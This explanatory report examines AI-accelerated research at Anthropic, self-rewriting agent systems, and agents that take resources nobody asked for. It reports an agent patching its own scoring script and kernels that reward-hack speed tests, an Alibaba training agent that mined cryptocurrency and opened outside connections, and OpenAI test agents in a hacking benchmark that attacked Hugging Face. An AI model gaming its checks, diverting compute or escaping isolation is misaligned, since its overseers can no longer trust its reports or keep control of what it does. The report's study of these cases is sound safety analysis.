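Instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain any of these cases. ChaosGPT's user supplied the ambition that Omohundro and Bostrom had tried to derive from ordinary goals, and an agent told not to go bankrupt has an explicit reason to keep earning money. If most dangerous agents are like this, the important questions are who can launch them, what they can do, and how well banks and cloud companies can stop them. Turner has moved towards this position. In 2024 he wrote that he had become less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

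But an instruction to gain resources usually comes with limits. Fall asked for money, which is level 1 on the scale of instruction, and ruled out illegal ways to get it, which would be level 4. An agent that seeks resources only because someone told it to should stop at such a limit, but one that has picked up reasons of its own may not. The difference also affects who is responsible, because ordering an agent to steal is an offence that a court can understand, while a person who told it to earn money honestly may not know that it has stolen anything.

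### What each view predicts

The "defect" column in the table covers faults in training as well as poor sandboxing and permissions. The "misuse" column covers the view that people's instructions will be the main source of trouble. That view is compatible with either of the other two.

| Level of instruction | Instrumental convergence | Defect | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Told to acquire | Agents obey, and exceed the stated limits when that pays | Agents obey and keep to the limits unless something is faulty | Most serious harm happens here |
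| 2. Permitted but not asked | Agents use whatever helps enough to be worth the effort | Agents use what the task needs, apart from bad habits | Little harm, since a person set the allowance |
| 3. Neither asked nor permitted | Common across different models when the gain is large and objections are unlikely | Confined to particular models or environments, and ends after repair | Less harm than at level 1 |
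| 4. Expressly forbidden | Continues when the gain outweighs any weight the agent gives to the ban | Rarer than level 3 where the cause was ambiguity, and ends after repair | Mostly a by-product of orders such as "make a profit" |

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same task with and without an explicit ban on acquiring the resource. If the ban stops the behaviour even when nobody appears to be watching, the agent had probably misjudged what it was allowed to do, and clearer instructions are enough to fix the problem. If the behaviour continues, researchers can vary how much the resource helps, to tell deliberate planning from a trained habit.

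## How much do coding agents speed up AI research today?

METR concluded in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. METR had what it called unprecedented access to the company's internal data. The assessment is the best evidence so far on whether coding agents speed up AI research, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting material before publication.

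### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

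METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely because research gets harder over time and depends on a growing supply of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

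The most precise evidence comes from benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought roughly as much progress as the two years before it.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the construction of the scale. Capability has no natural unit, so whether 10 points near the top of the index represent as much progress as 10 points lower down depends on assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about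 equally well.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi calls that view reasonable given the public data but thinks the unreleased models refute it. Those models make a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump, but they cover only a few months.

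METR found a smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled, from 1 to 2. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then make the whole laboratory about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The speed-up would be about 1.3 if AI's share were 50%, and 2 if it were 100%.

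This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that research without AI would have continued at least as fast as before. In its August risk report, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. If progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out, AI is contributing more than the figure of 1.7 implies.

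METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

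AI still mostly assists researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" there. METR was therefore measuring assisted recursive self-improvement.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This counts against the view that scarce compute is already holding research back, but METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its current view. A doubled pace also doesn't mean that the improvement loop sustains itself, since the speedup may be temporary.

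### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

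Outsiders therefore can't recalculate AI's share of the acceleration, see how close Anthropic is to running short of compute for experiments, or judge its forecasts. METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled these questions, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

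Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could also help other laboratories go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to whatever speeds up research the most, so redactions will tend to remove the evidence the public most needs.

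METR also disclosed problems with the assessment process. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

### Why Anthropic reported less than a doubling

In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the apparent contradiction between these statements and METR's conclusion six weeks later comes from differences in dates and definitions.

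The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, while METR's figure includes some that Anthropic finished training in the autumn. Even in July, the acceleration was close to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on both the public version of the August report and a private one. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In that version, Anthropic wrote that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

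METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A doubling of benchmark growth is not enough by itself to cross the threshold. Zinner explains that a year must bring as much progress as two years would have at a baseline pace. Anthropic uses two baselines, the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

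The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average, but by 13 points a year during the fastest long stretch. A current rate of 19 points a year is then 1.9 times the average rate but only about 1.5 times the fastest. METR allows that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 was unusually slow, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration that matters for the policy.

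In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

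The company did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected. McCandlish had promised a report, due within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. As of 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic was still saying that more would follow.

### Why shares of work and code counts mislead

Anthropic's best-known figures show how much of its work AI does, but not how much faster the company moves as a result. AI wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, and Claude "led" 26% of its research work in August. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and an agent writes 80% of the code. If checking that code takes the researcher as long as writing it would have, there is no speed-up. If checking takes no time, the researcher finishes a week's work in 60% of a week, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

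Claims from other laboratories have the same limitation. OpenAI's standard for a "research intern" is a system that can do tasks worth days of staff time. That describes the size of job an agent can finish, not how fast the company improves its models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, but we can't compare that figure with Anthropic's share unless both companies count code the same way.

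Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. But Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his model and conclusion.

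A simpler calculation than Kwa's shows how much the answer depends on such assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to C^a, where C is the amount of useful code and a is the importance of code relative to a researcher's other work, which stays the same.

| Importance of code (a) | Output with 8 times the useful code | Output with 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
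| 1/3 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 1/4 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

The last column would apply if agents wrote twice as many lines as people do for the same job. An eightfold increase in code could then mean anything from a modest gain to nearly a tripling.

Agents can write code that works but that nobody wants. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. This objection applies less directly to Anthropic's figure, which counts only code that the company has merged. But even good code adds little if the experiment was not worth running. In Kirgis and colleagues' test on unpublished NeurIPS papers, the agents did all the engineering, and a count of code or experiments would have shown a large gain, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

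Speed-ups on single tasks can differ even more from the speed-up of a laboratory's research as a whole. In an internal test, Anthropic's models made training code run about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. Tom's Hardware, which reports these results, notes that they are self-reported and unaudited. The gain in the NanoGPT contest was much smaller, at about 1.5%, because volunteers had already refined that program for two years. A leading laboratory's most important training code is probably more like the contest program, since its engineers have had every reason to optimise it.

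### Why self-reports mislead

Anthropic's staff believe AI makes them much more productive than the company's overall pace suggests. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering.

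Even if each person works 12 times faster, the company might move only twice as fast. If staff work originally took up 55% of the time, and training runs and other fixed delays took up the rest, making the staff 12 times faster would double the overall speed. But if staff work took up two thirds of the time, making them four times faster would have the same effect. We therefore can't tell from the company's pace whether the polls are accurate.

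It is also unclear what people mean by such numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the post, it is very unlikely that AI was already helping that much.

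METR's best-known trial, in 2025, showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, doing randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so it may have been slight, but a substantial speed-up like the one they reported was very unlikely.

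AI tools have improved since then. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because some developers and tasks were not in the trial. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times faster and has no effect on the rest. If the developer leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will include only the rest and show no speed-up.

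A survey can include those tasks, but it relies on people's own impressions. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One would expect such a gap if people spent some of the time they saved on jobs they used to skip. The extra experiments at Anthropic may be such jobs, since researchers would presumably have tried the most promising ideas even when each took two days to program. METR is sceptical even of the lower figures.

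METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time, but thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish this.

### Other explanations of the acceleration

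METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times at Anthropic but only 1.4 times across all developers, perhaps partly because Anthropic was catching up. A laboratory that is behind can improve faster than the field by adopting methods that others have already proved. Catching up would not explain why the field as a whole sped up. If it is the main reason for the difference, Anthropic's rate should fall towards everyone else's once it has caught up. This explanation would become much less likely if the rate stayed near 1.9 for another year while Anthropic was in the lead.

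Another possibility is a temporary boost from methods that laboratories have only recently begun to use on a large scale. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If it accounts for 1% of a training budget, making it ten times larger increases the total by only 9%. At 10%, the same tenfold increase adds 90%. Before long, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the whole budget, and the boost ends even if coding agents remain just as useful.

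In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, popst makes a similar argument and adds that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before coding agents gave researchers much help. Most of that acceleration falls within METR's baseline period, which began in March 2024, so it can't explain why progress sped up again after October 2025. But it shows that the pace can change a lot for reasons other than AI assistance.

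METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule out a temporary boost, because a laboratory can shift compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how the share of compute it uses for reinforcement learning has changed and how much each increase improved its models. METR saw unpublished data on training compute in each area. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises related doubts about the jump at Mythos Preview, which could partly reflect unusually large training compute or tuning to internal benchmarks. METR's evidence makes the compute explanation less likely for the acceleration as a whole, but it doesn't rule out tuning.

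Progress may also have accelerated only on tasks that are easy to score, which largely make up the benchmarks in Anthropic's index. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects, so the estimate could instead be too low. Researchers could check whether the acceleration extends beyond easily scored tasks by repeating the NeurIPS test every few months with new questions and graders who don't know which model did the work. If the grades improved no faster than before while benchmark scores kept accelerating, that would suggest the doubling was real but limited to tasks that are easy to score.

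The most direct way to measure AI's share would be for a laboratory to randomly assign some teams to last year's models for a month, give the others the latest ones, and compare how much each group's work improved the next model. But researchers might refuse to give up their best tools, as the open-source developers did, and no company wants to slow down when it is competing with others. A less disruptive check would be to see whether progress speeds up after staff get each new model, and whether it speeds up most in the parts of training where agents do most of the work. METR's public report doesn't break down the acceleration by stage of training, so only people with access to Anthropic's data can look for that pattern.

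## Do systems that rewrite their own code keep improving?

AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up is hard to estimate because a laboratory's pace depends on people, chips and agents together. In some much smaller systems, an agent makes every change itself, which allows a cleaner test of whether one improvement makes the next one easier.

### One loop, three things to change

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. An agent proposes a change to a program, and the system runs the new version and scores it with a test. It keeps the change only if the score is good enough, then repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

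In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can prove this for most practical software, so today's self-rewriting systems test their changes instead.

The change may be to the agent's harness, to a training program, or to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A better training program benefits the next model trained with it.

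In a recursively self-improving system, the improved agent carries out the next round of improvement better than its predecessor would have. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because an agent that speeds up a program 20 times in a row may be no better at finding the 21st speed-up.

Suppose an agent at first finds one useful change in every 10 proposals. After five improvements the easy changes are gone, and the original agent would need 40 proposals to find the next one. If the improved agent needs only 20, its earlier improvements have halved the work. But 20 is still twice as many as it needed at first, so progress is slowing. Progress would accelerate only if the improved agent needed fewer than 10 proposals to find a gain of the same size.

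### Agents that rewrite their harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, their system picked an agent from an archive. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, chose a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent joined the archive as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but it could pick any agent in the archive.

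The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same improvements. For example, the editing tool was changed to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and the agent began to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

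The underlying model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same throughout. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares such an agent to a craftsman who can refit his workshop but not change his hands. It argues that progress levels off unless the changes keep making new changes possible, and proposes an experiment to test whether rewriting a harness can do that.

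Two comparison runs show that the gains depended on letting improved agents do the editing and on keeping an archive of earlier versions. When the original agent did all the editing, progress tapered off after the early iterations. When the system had no archive and always edited its latest version, one bad change held back every later version. In the full run, two of the versions leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents, but their descendants recovered. The comparison with the original agent is the best evidence of recursion so far, because the improved agents found changes that the original did not. It doesn't show that successive rounds became easier. A single run took about two weeks.

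The new harness also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised success on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%. Gains carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, while the one developed on Polyglot beat the original by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, later reran the system with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, success rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, so a separate team has reproduced the basic result. But on two other benchmarks the agent's final score was about one point lower than its starting score. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites three further studies in which harness improvements carried over only partly to new tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that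 repeated scoring on the same tasks favours changes that suit those tasks. This explanation is plausible, even though they are promoting a rival method.

Their own system, ELITE, does not use the scoring. In each generation, the agent writes seven different improvements into separate copies of its code. It then reads all seven and combines the parts that fit together into one new version. The system checks only that this version runs properly. The agent's success rate on the same 60 tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, and its scores on the two other benchmarks rose by 9.3 and 5.3 points.

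Most of that gain can come at once, and improvement did not appear to accelerate in either of two runs. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted version reached 81.7%, and four more accepted versions added only five points in total, with two declines along the way. Six of the seven first-round variants had reached at least 76.7% on their own, which suggests that the starting harness was easy to improve. In the other run, which used a different starting harness and Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted version solved one more task than the original, the next two added four, and the last three added two.

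### Whether an improved agent is better at improving

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, comes closest to testing this directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. An inner agent works on AI research tasks within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps the rewrite if the inner agent's solutions score better on data the inner agent has never seen.

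Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any task AIDE² had used. However, the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four.

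The engineers' agent did all the rewriting in this run, so the inner agent's gains never fed back into the search. Improvements became rarer as the run went on. The first six proposals produced two improvements, the next 79 produced five, and the last 14 produced none. A recursive system would have to overcome this kind of slowdown to keep improving.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They gave the outer role to the improved agent from step 47 and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. Their average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782 respectively. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. But the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and they say that doing enough further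 runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

Matching two years of engineering is impressive, even if the result was only a tie. But the test didn't include the simple agent that AIDE² started with, so it can't show how much the 47 steps improved the agent's ability to improve others. Weco AI, which built the system, also graded the results.

### Changes to training programs

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the loop to a training program in his 2026 project autoresearch. An agent repeatedly edits the program and keeps each edit that improves a measured result. By Karpathy's own figures, it made about 700 attempts and kept about 20 changes, or one in 35, which together cut training time by 11%. Each kept change saved about 0.6% on average, and none of them improved the agent itself.

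AlphaEvolve has worked on Google's own infrastructure. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's work on data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a model. Better scheduling frees computers a company already owns, and faster arithmetic shortens training runs. But if a routine takes a tenth of a run's time and becomes 25% faster, the run gets only 2% shorter.

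These savings could help Google train a better model for use in AlphaEvolve, but that loop would be slow and involve people. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays fixed. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that such systems do not establish open-ended self-improvement.

In an internal test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Within a year, the speed-up rose from about three times to about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. People had decided the goal and how to score it in advance.

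The rise from 3 to 52 is across different models doing the same exercise. It shows that newer models are much better at this part of AI research, an ability that an improvement loop would need. But no model in the test built on the faster code an earlier one had written, and people still directed the development of each new Claude.

Even a large gain on a fixed score may not hold at full scale. Anthropic also had Claude agents research how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

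### Changes to the model itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own weights without any training. The model could write code to read and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to test its changes. The largest model tested, a 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

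The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. After the edit, fewer answers reached the length limit. In one case, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, without giving an answer. The edit seems to have reduced this kind of repetition more than it added mathematical ability. Unlike many changes to a harness, though, it doesn't increase the compute needed for each answer.

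Smaller versions of the model failed. One with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The three edits it submitted each scored higher than the last, but every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated edits that all beat the original would score in rising order one time in six by chance. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to test repeated rounds, in which the edited model edits itself again.

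### The cost of checking

A loop that scores every change has to run each new version on many tasks, which can take more computation than the agent's intended work. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave several agents a series of 105 tasks from software projects and another of 89 command-line tasks. They separately counted the tokens each agent used to improve itself and those it used to do the tasks.

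In every setting, three elaborate methods spent more on improvement than on the tasks, and checking accounted for 75% to 94% of the improvement cost. On the 89 command-line tasks, one of these methods used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept and 182 million to do the tasks. Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' improvement tokens went to versions or skills that the agent never used again.

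A much simpler method matched or beat all three elaborate methods in accuracy with 66% to 71% fewer tokens. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about what had gone wrong, with no check on whether the note helped. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the note raised success from 69.7% to 78.7%, using 16% more tokens than an agent that learned nothing. The best elaborate method reached 77.5% with about four times as many tokens as that agent. The study used only two models and one order of the command-line tasks. An improvement that takes many tokens to find might also be worthwhile if the agent uses it over thousands of tasks.

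Checking also gets harder as improvements get smaller. Suppose two versions of an agent each attempt n separate tasks and succeed about half the time. Chance alone then produces differences with a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). For a real gain of δ to be twice that size, each version needs

n = 2/δ²

tasks. A gain of 10 percentage points takes 200 tasks to detect, and a gain of one point takes 20,000. An agent that proposed better changes would still face this cost unless it could tell without testing which of them worked.

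ELITE partly does this by reading the code. A run took about five hours and $8 in model use, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same model. But this approach sometimes led it to accept a version worse than the one before. ELITE also needed its quick checks that the code runs. Without them, three runs ended at an average of 59.4%, no better than where they started.

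### How the results compare

Only the last column of the table is about recursion. An asterisk marks results that companies or developers reported about their own systems.

| System | What changed | Did the gain carry over to new tasks? | Did the next round become easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Yes in the original study, mostly not in the rerun | Improved agents outdid the original as editors, but nobody showed that rounds got easier |
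| ELITE | Harness | Yes, to two other benchmarks | Not tested; most of the gain came first in one run |
| AIDE²* | Harness | Yes, to four benchmarks | Inconclusive |
| Methods in *The RSI Tax* | Harness, skills or notes | Sometimes, within the same series of tasks | Not tested; checking dominated the cost of the elaborate methods |
| Autoresearch* | Training program | Not established | No, the agent stayed the same |
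| AlphaEvolve* | Programs and infrastructure | Applied to many problems, with a new search for each | Not shown, since the search procedure stayed fixed |
| Anthropic's training-code task* | Training program | Not tested | Newer models did better, but people directed their development |
| Self-Rewriting | Weights | Yes, to new problems of the same kind | Not tested; each session started afresh |

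### How reward hacking can pass for improvement

A self-improvement loop keeps any change that raises the score, even one that exploits the test. It then builds on that change, and the chart of progress looks the same as it would for a real improvement. Luck can also make a useless change look like an improvement. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and scores vary by about two points from run to run, the highest-scoring change will appear to add about five points.

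Srikanth and colleagues documented reward hacking with kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. They asked their agents to make kernels faster and showed them only how fast each kernel ran by itself. They then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of model, to see how much of the speedup remained. For the agent that AIDE² had started with, they classed 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program as reward hacking, though those kernels looked like progress when judged only by their speed in isolation.

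The rate fell from 55% to 32% for the final agent, although the loop had never selected for honesty. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39%. With so few combinations, the difference between those two agents is only three cases, but the fall from 55% is larger.

The final agent had also patched the scoring script for one of its own tests. The original script failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a legitimate fix, and it probably was. But it could have raised the agent's grade without making the agent any better at research, and an agent that can edit its own tests could also make them easier to pass. The results on the four outside benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence of improvement than the rise in the grade.

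## Have agents taken resources nobody asked them to take?

In December 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, a coding agent they were training, had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task it had been given. This is the clearest published example of an AI system diverting compute to a purpose of its own, but the evidence consists of a few paragraphs in a long technical report.

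### ROME's unrequested mining

That report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mainly about how to build coding agents. The team trained ROME, an open-source model based on Alibaba's Qwen3, on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks such as repairing software and working at a command line. During reinforcement learning, ROME ran commands inside sandboxes and received rewards based on how well each attempt went.

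The team learned of the mining from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from its training results. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the engineers compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed ROME starting the steps that led to it. In one episode, ROME also opened a connection through which an outside computer could reach an Alibaba Cloud machine.

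According to the team, this behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction". No prompt asked for mining or outside connections, and the tasks required neither. That makes the mining a level 3 acquisition on the scale of instruction, meaning it was neither asked for nor permitted. It would be level 4 if the prompts also banned it, but the account doesn't quote them, so outsiders can't tell.

The team's account rests entirely on its own logs and leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge why this happened. It includes no transcript of ROME's reasoning, and the team doesn't say how many episodes there were, how much compute was diverted or who would have received the coins. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning but describes no experiment that tested this explanation.

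Chance is a simpler explanation for ROME's mining than instrumental convergence. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many different actions, and the internet text that models learn from includes plenty of material about hijacking cloud servers to mine. A model with free use of a server might occasionally do the same without any plan for the proceeds. Instrumental convergence would explain the mining as a way to get money for later use, but ROME's job ended when the attempt did, and nothing in the account suggests that it could have spent the coins before then.

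If training had rewarded the mining, even by accident, the mining should have become more common as training went on. The team saw no clear pattern over time, which is slight evidence that the mining was not a learned habit, although firewall alerts are a poor measure of how often it happened.

ROME could also have been following an instruction from someone other than the people training it. The team built its training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from developer forums, and a file in one of them might have contained mining software or text telling an agent to run it. The logs would look the same either way, because ROME would still have issued the commands. The team could test this by rerunning the affected tasks with and without the suspect files, and identifying the owner of the account that received the mining proceeds would provide a strong clue.

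### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is far more evidence about this attack, including a technical report from OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

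The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through a specified security flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

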